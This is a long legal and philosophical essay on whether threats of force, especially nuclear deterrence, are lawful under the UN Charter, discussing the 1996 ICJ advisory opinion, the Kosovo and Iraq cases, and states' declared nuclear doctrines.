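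Under the new approach, the lawyer examines the threat as a response to what the state already faces, as well as the force it might use later. Green and Grimal would allow a state to threaten force in response to an armed attack, a smaller use of force, or an imminent threat of an armed attack. They are unsure about an imminent threat of smaller force, and would accept a counter-threat there only if it was purely deterrent. They rule out threats in response to distant dangers, because the state still has time to try something else. They therefore judged American threats of force over Iran's nuclear programme unlawful, since any danger from Iran was at most potential.

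The largest departure from symmetry concerns small uses of force. Suppose a few foreign soldiers camp just inside a state's border and skirmish with its troops. The Court has held that a "mere frontier incident" is not an armed attack, so the state may not respond with force in self-defence. Green and Grimal think it should still be allowed to threaten force, because a threat is milder than the violence it answers. Their position is appealing, but it would let a state threaten to do what the law forbids. A foreign government that knows the law would fear the threat only if it expected the state to break the law.

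Green and Grimal also see a paradox in the symmetry rule. Force is necessary only when nothing milder will work, and a threat is milder than force. A state could then lawfully threaten force only once it was clear that threats would fail, which would make threats useless. But the paradox arises only if necessity is tested when the state makes the threat. If the test instead assumes that the act the threat was meant to prevent has happened, the threat has already failed, and force may well be the only remedy left.

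Green and Grimal's argument about proportionality is harder to answer. They say nobody can calculate in advance exactly how much force an attack will justify, so a threat should be judged by what is needed to deter. In an example they adapt from Sadurska, a state suffering a massive conventional attack could lawfully threaten a nuclear strike if nothing else would make the attacker stop, even though the strike itself would probably be disproportionate. Smith objects that this completely disregards humanitarian law, because the threat is to kill indiscriminately. The difficulty of calculation also affects fewer cases than Green and Grimal suggest. Borderline cases are hard to judge, but a threat to destroy a capital over a shelled border post is excessive on any estimate.

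Governments can abuse both approaches, since almost all of them describe their threats as defensive. Green and Grimal reply that states constantly make threats anyway, and that clear criteria would at least expose the threats that are obviously not defensive. That is a good reason to have criteria, but not a reason to prefer theirs to the symmetry rule, which has fewer.

### Haiti and Yugoslavia

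Two threats from the 1990s show how much the lawfulness of a threat can depend on the Security Council. In each, a powerful state or alliance demanded that a government stop abusing its own people and threatened military action if it refused.

Haiti's army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. On 31 July 1994 the Security Council authorised member states to form a multinational force and use "all necessary means" to remove the military leaders and restore the elected government. In September President Bill Clinton publicly told the leaders to leave or be forced out. Former President Jimmy Carter was still negotiating with them in the Haitian capital when American paratroopers took off. The leaders agreed to step down, and the troops landed the next day without resistance.

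Clinton's ultimatum passes the test. X was the leaders' refusal to leave, which the Security Council had made a ground for force, and F was the operation it had authorised. The lawfulness of earlier American hints of an invasion is more doubtful, because the Council had not yet authorised force. Kleczkowska considers threats made in expectation of authorisation illegal, and later authorisation does not change what the target faced at the time. But a government that says "we will remove you if the Security Council authorises it" threatens only lawful force, because the authorisation is part of X.

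NATO had no such authorisation when it threatened Yugoslavia over Kosovo, a province with an ethnic Albanian majority. In September 1998 the Security Council had demanded that Yugoslav forces stop attacking civilians there, but had not authorised anyone to enforce the demand. In October NATO prepared air strikes and Solana announced the threat. President Slobodan Milosevic then agreed to withdraw some forces and admit international monitors, and the Council endorsed those agreements. Fighting resumed, and NATO renewed the threat in January 1999.

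When Yugoslavia protested in February, Kleczkowska recounts, it cited Article 53 of the Charter, which bars regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. Even if NATO was an alliance for collective self-defence and not a regional organisation in that sense, it could not justify its threats as self-defence, because Yugoslavia had not attacked any of its members. On 24 March NATO began an eleven-week bombing campaign, which ended with an agreement whose own validity is open to question.

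NATO threatened to use force if Yugoslavia refused to comply, but neither self-defence nor a Security Council decision made that refusal a ground for force. The threat was unlawful unless states may use force without authorisation to stop atrocities, as some of NATO's members argued and most developing countries denied. The symmetry rule cannot settle that dispute, but it means that the threat and the bombing were either both lawful or both unlawful.

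Sadurska's approach gives a less stable answer. In October 1998 NATO's threat appeared to have produced a truce and spared lives, which would count in its favour. By the following spring much the same threat had ended in a war. A government deciding whether to make or obey a threat needs to know its legal position at the time. The Security Council's endorsement of the October agreements suggests that governments may welcome what an unlawful threat achieves, but the Council had pointedly declined to authorise the threat itself.

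### Is it wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

Philosophers have asked a moral version of the same question, mostly about nuclear weapons. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* treats a threat as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, and argues that it needs a different moral assessment from the use of force. But a sincere threat also involves an intention, and many people believe that intending to do wrong is itself wrong.

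The American philosopher Gregory Kavka challenged that belief in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Kavka imagined someone who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention is very likely to work, and the retaliation would do no more harm than the attack. If the attack came anyway, however, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. The argument then runs as follows:

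1. Forming the intention would very probably prevent an enormous harm.
2. When the stakes are this high, the right act is the one with the best expected consequences.
3. It is therefore right to form the intention.
4. If deterrence failed, retaliating would kill innocent people for no sufficient benefit, and would be wrong.
5. It can therefore be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out.

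Kavka argued that a bad intention is usually bad because it leads to a bad act, whereas a deterrent intention has effects of its own. It changes what the opponent does, and if it succeeds, the retaliation never takes place. Kavka also saw that a good and rational person who knows that retaliation would be wrong may be unable to intend it sincerely. Such a person might then have a duty to become worse, by cultivating a character that would retaliate. A state could do the equivalent by choosing officers who would launch without hesitation.

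The legal philosopher John Finnis, with Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, took the opposite view in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They held that deliberately killing innocent people is always wrong, and that Western deterrence rested partly on a threat to destroy Soviet cities. They argued that someone who resolves to kill if a condition is met has already chosen to kill, even if by luck the condition never arises. In their view, a government could not escape this objection by bluffing, because even if the leader secretly meant never to fire, the policy depended on many other people who were prepared to carry it out.

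The three also rejected Kavka's second premise. In their view, nobody can measure lives, freedom and justice on a single scale, so no calculation can show that deterrence has the best consequences. They concluded that the West should give up its nuclear deterrent at once, even if the Soviet Union kept its own and came to dominate the West. That conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who accepts an absolute ban on killing the innocent. Those who would allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe have reason to side with Kavka if the threat is likely to work.

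Finnis and his co-authors come close to the symmetry rule, because they too argue that a threat is wrong because the threatened act would be wrong. But their reason is that they condemn the intention, even when it is secret, whereas Article 2(4) concerns what a state communicates, even when it is bluffing.

Kavka's argument supports an exception to symmetry of the kind Green and Grimal propose for nuclear threats. But it applies only if the attack is likely without the threat, nothing milder would prevent it, and the threat would work. Outsiders can seldom check these conditions, and every nuclear-armed state would say that its own threats met them. One can therefore accept that a government might sometimes be morally right to make such a threat and still oppose writing the exception into law, where rivals could all claim it against one another. Without the exception, however, the law may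 forbid a threat that would have prevented a war. A government would not face this dilemma if at least some nuclear retaliation were lawful, because it could then threaten only that.

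## What did the International Court of Justice say about nuclear deterrence in 1996?

The hardest question before the International Court of Justice in its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996 was whether any nuclear retaliation could be lawful. The judges agreed that nuclear weapons are subject to the same general rules as other weapons, but they split evenly on a paragraph that left open what those rules mean for a state fighting for its survival.

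### How the question reached the Court

The case began with a campaign that Gilbert Guillaume, the French judge, describes in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (1996). In 1992, an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear arms joined other groups to launch the "World Court Project", which sought a declaration that threatening or using nuclear weapons was illegal. The groups lobbied governments to request an opinion, and the judges received thousands of letters. Guillaume wondered whether the request could still count as the UN's own, but accepted it, partly because no government had objected on that ground.

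The UN General Assembly brought deterrence before the Court by asking about the threat of nuclear weapons as well as their use. On 15 December 1994 it voted by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether international law permitted "the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance". The assembly of the World Health Organization had asked the Court only about use in May 1993, and the Court turned that request down for lack of jurisdiction.

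Twenty-eight states filed written statements, and twenty-two spoke at hearings in the autumn of 1995. The United States, Russia, Britain and France took part, but China did not. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke as members of Japan's delegation.

Several Western governments, including the American, British and French, wanted the Court to decline the request. They argued that the question was too abstract, that an answer might disturb disarmament negotiations, and that the judges would have to make new law. The Court replied that its task was to find out whether relevant rules existed, and that the objection about making new law assumed they did not. It added that whether it could give a complete answer was "an entirely different question".

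States that considered nuclear weapons illegal pointed out that nobody had used one in war since 1945, and took this as evidence that governments believed the law forbade it. They also cited treaties restricting the weapons and a long series of General Assembly resolutions condemning them. They argued that a nuclear explosion would harm soldiers and civilians alike, and that its fallout would spread into neutral countries. Some maintained that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat.

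The nuclear-armed states and their allies answered that they had always reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence, and that circumstances justifying their use had fortunately never arisen. They relied on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons. They argued that because the treaty accepted possession, it must also accept that use was sometimes lawful. Britain gave the example of a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, which might kill few civilians. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* (1996) quotes the British Attorney-General's argument that proportionality depends on the danger facing the victim. The Attorney-General said that a law denying a victim its only effective means of defence because the aggressor had hit hard enough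 would be "an aggressor's charter".

### Paragraph 48 and the word "necessarily"

The Court began with the UN Charter, which does not mention any particular weapon. A state that defends itself with nuclear weapons must therefore meet the usual conditions of necessity and proportionality. The Court did not think proportionality alone ruled out nuclear weapons in every case, but it told states to bear in mind their "profound risks", including escalation.

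After stating the symmetry rule in paragraph 47, the Court considered whether possessing nuclear weapons is itself a threat. It wrote in paragraph 48 that possession "may indeed justify an inference of preparedness to use" them. Deterrence goes further, because it works only if the intention to use them is credible. But the Court did not conclude that either possession or deterrence automatically breaches Article 2(4), saying instead that this depends on the use of force the state has in mind.

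A nuclear threat is unlawful under paragraph 48 of the opinion if the threatened force would be directed against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or against the purposes of the UN. A threat to use force in defence is also unlawful if that force "would necessarily violate the principles of necessity and proportionality".

The word "necessarily" makes a general deterrent posture very hard to condemn under the Charter. Suppose a government announces only that it may use nuclear weapons if an attack endangers its survival. Its statement covers many possible uses, from a small warhead fired at a fleet to the destruction of several cities. Under the Court's wording, the statement is unlawful only if *every* use it covers would be disproportionate. If the Court had written "could violate", the statement would be unlawful, because at least one of those uses would be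 disproportionate. A threat to destroy a capital over a shelled border post is much easier to condemn, because it names a single use.

Under this test, a government that stays vague is legally safer than one that publishes its targets, because it gives lawyers less to judge, yet it may be just as frightening. One way to limit this problem is to stress another phrase in the paragraph, "the particular use of force envisaged", and judge what the state actually plans instead of everything its words might cover. But states keep their nuclear war plans secret, so outsiders could rarely apply the test in this form.

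The word "necessarily" also applies only to the Charter's conditions for self-defence. A threat that satisfies paragraph 48 must still comply with humanitarian law, which the Court addressed later.

### Is there a ban on nuclear weapons as such?

The Court then found no rule that outlawed nuclear weapons by name, in the way that treaties of 1972 and 1993 outlaw biological and chemical weapons. Older treaties ban poison and poisonous gases, but states had understood them to cover only weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. Newer treaties limit where states may test or deploy nuclear weapons. Two of these cover Latin America and the South Pacific, and nuclear-armed states have promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons there. The Court thought that such treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one. Nuclear-armed states had also attached reservations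 to their promises, and the other parties had not objected.

The best evidence for a customary ban was General Assembly resolution 1653, adopted on 24 November 1961 by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. It declared that using nuclear weapons was "a direct violation of the Charter" and a crime against mankind and civilisation. Some later resolutions also condemned threats to use them. As Schwebel observed, the Assembly also asked in resolution 1653 for consultations on a treaty to prohibit the weapons, which was odd if the law already prohibited them.

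The Court agreed that Assembly resolutions can help show what states believe the law to be, but too many states had voted against these or abstained. It also noted that in 1961 the Assembly had reached its conclusion by applying general rules of war to nuclear weapons. If a specific ban had existed, the Assembly could have cited it.

In paragraph 67 of its advisory opinion, the Court stated that it "does not intend to pronounce" on the policy of deterrence. It noted only that a number of states had followed that policy during the Cold War and still did, and that states were deeply divided over what the long period without nuclear use meant. It therefore could not find *opinio juris*, a shared belief among states that the law requires a practice, for a ban.

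In paragraph 73 the Court acknowledged that a very large part of the international community wanted a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. But it found that the emergence of a customary rule was "hampered" by tension between the growing belief that such use is unlawful and "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". This reasoning did not require the Court to approve of deterrence. States that openly plan for the possible use of a weapon evidently do not believe the law forbids every use of it, and their belief counts as evidence whether or not the planning is lawful.

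### Humanitarian law and the survival of a state

Even without a specific ban, the general rules of humanitarian law might prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. The Court singled out two principles. States must never attack civilians, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. They must also not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm than is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military aim.

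In paragraph 78 the Court then said that if using a weapon in a certain way would break humanitarian law, threatening to use it in that way would too. This applies the symmetry rule to a different branch of law, and the Court gave no authority for it. Guillaume saw reason for "the gravest doubts" about whether the rules of 1907, from which much of this law derives, applied to threats of nuclear use. But no nuclear-armed state had disputed the point, and he accepted that the Court could only take note of the consensus.

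The nuclear-armed states had also accepted that humanitarian law governs the use of their weapons, but they denied that it rules out every use. The Court was not persuaded by the example of small, "clean" weapons, because no government had explained precisely what circumstances would justify using one, or whether a limited strike would tend to escalate into an all-out exchange. In paragraph 95 it called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but said it lacked the evidence to conclude that every use would "necessarily" break the law "in any circumstance".

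In paragraph 96 the Court recognised every state's right to survive, and to defend itself when its survival is at stake. It said it could not ignore the policy of deterrence, to which "an appreciable section of the international community" had adhered for many years, or the reservations of the nuclear-armed states. It therefore concluded in paragraph 97 that it could not say definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

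Paragraph 97 concerns only use, but in the final ruling the Court wrote "threat or use". It never explained how the extreme case applies to threats. One reading is that the danger must already exist when a state makes the threat. The Court would then have left open only threats made in the middle of a desperate war, whereas governments make most deterrent threats in peacetime. The other reading is that a state need only threaten to act if such a danger arises, in which case the Court left open a large part of ordinary nuclear deterrence. The second reading fits better with paragraph 47, where the Court judged a conditional threat by the force that would follow once the condition was met.

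### The findings and the tied vote

By thirteen votes to one the Court decided to answer the General Assembly. Its answer, in paragraph 105, has six parts.

| Part | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | International law contains no specific authorisation of the threat or use of nuclear weapons. | Unanimous |
| B | It contains no comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons as such. | 11 to 3 |
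| C | A nuclear threat or use of force that is contrary to Article 2(4) and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful. | Unanimous |
| D | A nuclear threat or use should also be compatible with humanitarian law and with treaties on nuclear weapons. | Unanimous |
| E | A nuclear threat or use would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot decide definitively about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake. | 7 to 7, decided by the President's casting vote |
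| F | States must pursue, and bring to a conclusion, negotiations on nuclear disarmament. | Unanimous |

Fourteen of the Court's usual fifteen judges took part, which made a tie possible. The Court's Statute gives the President a casting vote in a tie, and Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria used it in favour of part E.

The seven judges who voted against part E had different reasons, so the tie was not a split between those who thought nuclear weapons lawful and those who thought them unlawful. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma also voted against part B, and *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* explains that three of the dissenters rejected the decision because it did not find a categorical ban. Schwebel, Guillaume and Rosalyn Higgins, by contrast, did not believe that the law banned every use. Shigeru Oda thought that the Court should not have taken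 the case. Journalists who wrote of "an evenly divided court" missed these differences, as Trident Ploughshares complains in *And now, abolition*.

The judges also had to vote on the two halves of part E together. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* agrees with the first half, apart from a reservation about the word "generally", but objects to the second. Weeramantry and Koroma wanted a stricter rule than the first half provided. Counting these three and the seven who voted for part E, at least ten of the fourteen judges thought that nuclear threats or use would generally, if not always, be unlawful.

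People soon simplified the opinion. In November 1996 a member of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, asked what the government had done to enforce the Court's finding that nuclear weapons were illegal. The government replied by restating both halves of part E (Oireachtas, 1996). Trident Ploughshares, a British campaign against nuclear weapons, published an essay claiming that the Court had for almost all purposes made deterrence itself illegal. Guillaume concluded the opposite, that the Court had implicitly recognised deterrence as lawful.

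Both go beyond what the Court held. None of its six findings mentions deterrence. The Court did state rules about threats in paragraphs 47, 48 and 78 of its reasoning, and it wrote that points left out of the final paragraph kept "all their importance". Under those rules, a particular deterrent threat can be unlawful. But on the policy of deterrence itself, the Court only observed that many states follow it and that this has held back a customary ban. The Court also left aside several related questions, including a state's use of nuclear weapons within its own borders and, apart from a remark on proportionality, their use in reprisal.

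### Should the practice of deterrence shape the law?

All fourteen judges wrote their own opinions. Those who discussed the practice of deterrence disagreed about whether it should have influenced the Court at all, and the seven who voted for part E were as divided on this as the others.

Shi Jiuyong, the Chinese judge, voted for every finding, but in *Declaration of Judge Shi* (Shi, 1996) he rejected the references to deterrence. He considered deterrence a policy that some states used in their relations with others, with no legal significance in deciding whether a customary ban had formed. He wrote that the law should regulate deterrence, "not vice versa". He also objected to describing the nuclear-armed states and the allies they protected as "an appreciable section of the international community". They were powerful, he argued, but made up no large proportion of more than 185 states, all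 equal in law.

The German judge Carl-August Fleischhauer also voted for every finding, but took nearly the opposite view of deterrence. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* (1996), he conceded that not everything states habitually do helps to make law, since much of it is mere courtesy or convenience. But he counted deterrence as state practice in the legal sense, because states had based it specifically on the right of self-defence and other states had tolerated it knowing this.

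Schwebel, the Court's American vice-president, gave more weight to the practice of powerful states. The five permanent members of the Security Council had practised deterrence, and their allies had supported it for almost fifty years. He did not think this proved nuclear weapons lawful, since many states had protested vehemently, but he thought it was enough to prevent a belief that they were unlawful from becoming law. He was also more willing than the Court to call deterrence a threat. "If a threat of possible use did not inhere in deterrence," he wrote, "deterrence would not deter."

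Shi is right that the Court may not adjust the law to suit a policy, but goes too far in denying deterrence any legal significance. A customary ban depends on what states believe, so the Court could hardly ignore the states that openly rejected it. Shi's objection is stronger against paragraph 96. By then the Court had found that no customary ban existed and was asking whether nuclear use could comply with humanitarian law, and states' support for deterrence does not show that a nuclear explosion can spare civilians.

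In her dissenting opinion, Higgins (1996) reasoned that if many states believe using nuclear weapons in an extreme case might be compatible with the Charter, they presumably also believe it would not violate humanitarian law. That is possible, but deterrence is weak evidence of that belief. A government can rely on a nuclear threat for decades because it expects never to carry it out, without having decided whether doing so would be lawful.

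Weeramantry, the Sri Lankan judge, thought such beliefs were incompatible with the humanitarian rules. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* holds that the use or threat of nuclear weapons is illegal in any circumstance, and distinguishes deterrence from mere possession. He argued that a single bomb that can flatten a city does not discriminate between soldiers and civilians. Some states had argued that the weapons are not designed to cause needless suffering, which is only a side effect. Weeramantry answered that anyone who acts deliberately must be taken to intend the natural and foreseeable consequences. The Los Alamos Study Group, an American disarmament organisation, quotes his objection to a world order that "makes safety the result of terror".

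Schwebel agreed that firing nuclear weapons in quantity at an enemy's cities and industries could not be lawful, but he thought some other uses might be. A nuclear depth charge might lawfully sink a submarine that was about to launch nuclear missiles, since it would cause no immediate civilian casualties and far less radiation than the missiles. He saw a strike on an army in a desert as an intermediate case that might be lawful in some circumstances. Higgins also denied that suffering alone makes the use of nuclear weapons unlawful, because the law requires weighing suffering against military necessity. But Higgins thought that only the survival of a state, or the need to prevent vast suffering among its people, could outweigh the harm that nuclear weapons usually cause.

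These examples make it hard to derive an absolute ban from general principles. But they would justify few of the threats on which nuclear deterrence rests, because most of those are not threats to sink a lone submarine.

### The warning to Iraq

Schwebel's main evidence that a nuclear threat can be lawful came from the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council authorised a US-led coalition to use "all necessary means" to liberate the country. Iraq had already used poison gas against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens, and the coalition's commanders feared it would use it again.

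On 9 January 1991 the American Secretary of State, James Baker, met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker warned that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against American forces, "the American people will demand vengeance", and the United States had the means to exact it. He said the United States would then aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. "That is not a threat, it is a promise," he said. Baker wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately left the impression that such an attack could bring tactical nuclear retaliation. President George H. W. Bush had already decided against a nuclear response, but Baker saw "obviously no reason" to tell the Iraqis.

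Iraq did not use the weapons, although it had loaded biological agents into roughly 200 warheads and bombs. In 1995 Aziz told Rolf Ekeus, the UN's chief weapons inspector in Iraq, that his government had held back because it expected nuclear retaliation. Schwebel called Baker's threat "calculated" and "apparently successful", and asked whether anyone could seriously maintain that it was unlawful. He thought it had upheld the principles of the Charter.

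The evidence Schwebel himself printed is less certain than this conclusion suggests. Ekeus told the US Senate that "one should be very careful about buying" Aziz's account, because it might be a convenient way to explain Iraq's defeat. Baker had also explicitly threatened to overthrow the regime, and that threat could have deterred Saddam Hussein even if he gave no thought to nuclear weapons.

Success does not make a threat lawful, and Schwebel denied relying on it. He argued separately from the old right of reprisal in wartime, which lets a state answer an enemy's illegal attack with a proportionate act that would otherwise be illegal, in order to stop further attacks. Whether this covers Baker's threat depends on what he threatened. A limited strike on Iraqi forces in the desert would fall within the cases Schwebel thought might be lawful. But Aziz said Iraq had expected nuclear weapons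 "against Baghdad", a city of millions, and Schwebel had called large-scale nuclear attacks on cities unlawful. A threat against Baghdad may have worked better because it was more terrifying, but it is much harder to defend.

### Did the Court fail to answer?

Several judges accused the Court of declaring a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"), meaning that it declined to decide because the law does not settle the question. Schwebel called it "an astounding conclusion" that the Court should have no opinion on the most important question of the age about the use of force, and thought the Court would have done better not to reply. Koroma, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, found the undecided half of part E "unsustainable" under existing law. Higgins thought it inconsistent for the Court to dismiss the objection that it would have to legislate and then plead that the law was uncertain.

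Higgins also thought the reasoning incomplete. The Court had listed the principles of humanitarian law but never applied them systematically to nuclear weapons. The word "generally" might refer to the number of cases, to certain types of weapon, or to exceptions that the Court did not name. Worse, the Court had found a general conflict with humanitarian law but left the extreme case undecided. That left open whether a state could lawfully break that law to save itself, a right that no nuclear-armed state had claimed.

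Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, defended the result, arguing that the Court could not say "what the law does not say" and that its honesty might lead states to repair the law. Guillaume, though critical of the opinion, also blamed the law more than the judges. In the fullest account of the difficulty, Fleischhauer argued that self-defence and humanitarian law ranked equally, that nuclear weapons had brought them into conflict, and that no rule determined which should prevail. He thought that the Court should have looked for the "smallest common denominator", and that this would allow nuclear weapons as a last resort against an attack threatening a state's existence, though only within an "extremely narrow" margin.

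If the law is silent, it is unclear what a state may do. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Court's predecessor held that one cannot presume restrictions on a state's independence. Guillaume applied the same idea, reasoning that if the law gave no guidance in the extreme case, states were free to act as they wished, and so the Court had in effect recognised deterrence as lawful. Bedjaoui rejected this inference. He insisted that the Court had not left "the door ajar" and had neither given permission nor imposed a prohibition. He added that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above that of mankind, which a nuclear war might end.

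Bedjaoui's reading is closer to the text. The law can impose requirements even when judges cannot decide what they are, and every judge, including Guillaume, voted for part D, which subjects nuclear threats to humanitarian law. But Bedjaoui's reading does little to restrain a government that already believes its weapons are lawful, because the Court did not tell it to stop.

The defence that the Court merely reported the law is only half convincing. The judges had good reason to be uncertain about the facts, because they could not know whether a state could ever use a nuclear weapon without killing civilians indiscriminately or starting a wider nuclear war, and the governments that said it could had given them few details. But they did not need those facts to answer Higgins's point about the law. They could have held that a state may use or threaten nuclear weapons, even to save itself, only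 if the use would comply with humanitarian law. Bedjaoui himself believed this, and the American, British and Russian governments had already told the Court that humanitarian law applied to their weapons.

Such an answer would have made clear that each government has to show that its own nuclear weapons could pass the test, though it would not have settled whether any could. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, Surabhi Ranganathan describes a longer trend of the Court declining nuclear cases on formalistic grounds, from French atmospheric tests in 1974 to later claims by the Marshall Islands. The Court did answer in 1996, but it left unresolved the situation in which nuclear-armed states most insist that they may need their weapons.

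## Can nuclear-armed states square their postures with the ban?

Because the Court did not rule on deterrence, nuclear-armed states have had to explain how their postures comply with Article 2(4). They and the lawyers who agree with them make four arguments. The first is that these states say they would use force only in self-defence. The second and third are that a posture is not legally a threat, either because it is not directed at anyone in particular or because it concerns an emergency that may never come. The fourth is that other states have accepted deterrence for so long that it cannot be illegal. All four depend on governments' declarations, which differ considerably.

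### What governments have declared

The five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises have all published conditions under which they might use their weapons. All five have also given negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against certain states that have none. Only some of these promises also rule out threatening to use them. The last column of the table follows the comparison of these promises in *Nuclear Threats under International Law Part I* (Hood and Cormier, 2024).

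| State | When it might use nuclear weapons | Does its general promise to non-nuclear states also rule out threats? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Only in reply to a nuclear attack | Yes, in all circumstances |
| Russia | In reply to an attack on itself or its allies with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus | No, its promise covers only use |
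| France | In extreme circumstances of self-defence, to protect "vital interests" that it does not define | No, its promise covers only use |
| United Kingdom | In extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies | Yes, if they belong to the NPT and are not in material breach of it, but Britain may review the promise |
| United States | In extreme circumstances, to defend the vital interests of itself, its allies and its partners | Yes, if they belong to the NPT and comply with it |

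China has promised no first use since its first nuclear test in 1964 and repeated the promise in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. Russia, by contrast, has loosened its conditions for nuclear use. Its 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack endangered the state's existence. The version Putin signed in November 2024 lowered that condition to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territory. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear-armed state as a joint attack.

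The American entry comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, issued under President Joe Biden. Successive American governments have declined to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, largely because of their allies. Dodge and Payne (2024) argue in *No First Use* that American protection of other countries rests on the option of being the first to escalate to nuclear weapons.

Among the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, Pakistan has pledged unconditionally not to threaten non-nuclear states. India's 1999 draft doctrine offered a narrower pledge that excluded allies of nuclear powers. North Korea's 2022 law contains a similar pledge, with an exception for states that join a nuclear-armed state in attacking it. Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, has made no such pledge.

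A government's public promise binds it in law if the government meant to be bound, and lawyers disagree about which promises qualify. Hood and Cormier think China's probably does, and they report that in 2023 France said it regarded its own as binding. If France may not lawfully use nuclear weapons against a particular non-nuclear state, under the symmetry rule it may not lawfully threaten to use them either, even though its general promise does not mention threats. France has also made a narrower promise that does cover threats. According to *‘All Options Are on the Table’*, that promise applies to four nuclear-weapon-free zones, and France has reserved its right of self-defence.

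### Force only in self-defence

A government that relies on self-defence admits that its posture is a threat but says the threat is lawful. It has to show that it promises nuclear force only in self-defence, that a threat of lawful force is lawful, and that at least some of the force it promises would be lawful. Paragraph 47 of the Court's opinion largely establishes that a threat of lawful force is lawful.

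The first point is true of most declared policies, but less clearly of Russia's. Russia claims Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions as its own territory, so under its doctrine a Ukrainian campaign to recover them could threaten Russian "territorial integrity". But Ukraine would be defending itself, so Russia could not lawfully respond with any force, and a threat to use even a small nuclear weapon would be unlawful.

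Most of the dispute is about whether nuclear retaliation could ever be lawful. Force in self-defence must help to stop an attack or prevent an imminent one. Suppose a state has lost several cities to a nuclear strike, but its submarines can still fire. If the attacker has more missiles in silos, destroying the silos might save lives, so the strike could be necessary. If the attacker has nothing left to fire, destroying its cities would protect nobody and would be punishment, which self-defence does not cover.

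The nuclear strikes that are easiest to defend in law, such as those on missile silos, are often not the ones that deter most. Once a state has launched its missiles, its silos are empty, and the retaliation it fears most is against its cities and government.

Some states also promise nuclear retaliation for attacks with non-nuclear weapons. Hood and Cormier (*Nuclear Threats under International Law Part II*, 2024) can imagine a nuclear strike being necessary to repel a nuclear attack, but find it hard to see how one would be necessary against chemical or biological weapons. A state with strong conventional forces would struggle to show that it was, though a weak state would have a better case if it could not otherwise stop a biological attack.

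Even when a strike is necessary, the attacker must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. A missile field in an empty region is a military target, but the most efficient way to destroy a buried silo is to explode a warhead close to the ground, which throws up large amounts of radioactive dust. This also endangers neutral countries. According to Drummond (2021), in *UK Nuclear Deterrence Policy and International Law*, a weapon of at least 10 kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb was somewhat larger) would almost certainly harm a state other than its target if it exploded less than 200 metres above land.

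The United States has tried to meet the humanitarian objection in its planning. In 2013 it published guidance directing planners to apply the principles of distinction and proportionality, and not to target civilians intentionally. But ministries, command posts and arms factories are often in or near large cities, so a strike on them can kill a great many civilians even if it does not target them. The guidance makes it more plausible that some uses would be lawful, but it does not show that a large retaliatory strike could be.

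Francis Grimal, who with James Green defended a broad right to threaten force, is also cautious here. In the University of Buckingham's *Publication of the week*, Grimal wrote that a state would meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality "only under exceptional circumstances", and placed nuclear self-defence at "the very edge of the spectrum". That seems right. Self-defence can justify a threat to destroy an attacker's remaining launchers in thinly populated country, but not a threat to destroy the attacker's society.

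Lawyers also disagree about whether a peacetime posture has to satisfy humanitarian law. Monique Cormier and Anna Hood, in *‘All Options Are on the Table’*, judge deterrence doctrines only by the Charter, because governments design them to prevent wars, whereas humanitarian law regulates wars already under way. Gro Nystuen, whose work they discuss, argues that even in wartime humanitarian law itself forbids only threats to leave no survivors and threats meant mainly to spread terror among civilians.

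Drummond finds the narrow reading hard to reconcile with the Court's words. The Court held that a threat is unlawful if the force would be illegal "for whatever reason", which could include humanitarian law or the law of neutrality. Drummond's reading of the opinion is the better one, since every judge voted for the finding that nuclear threats should be compatible with humanitarian law. It also makes Nystuen's criticism less important, because the Charter would then ban the threat, and humanitarian law would only help decide whether the threatened force was illegal.

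### Britain and first use

Drummond applies this reasoning to one country, in an argument first published in 2019. The Court left open only an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake, so Drummond concludes that every other use of nuclear weapons is unlawful. He takes "survival" to mean the physical survival of a population and its infrastructure, which he thinks only a nuclear attack could endanger. He adds that an expected nuclear attack is less extreme than one that has begun.

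Britain has refused to rule out a nuclear response in either situation, saying it does "not want to simplify the calculations of a potential aggressor". By Drummond's reasoning, this policy threatens some force that would be unlawful, so the threat itself is unlawful.

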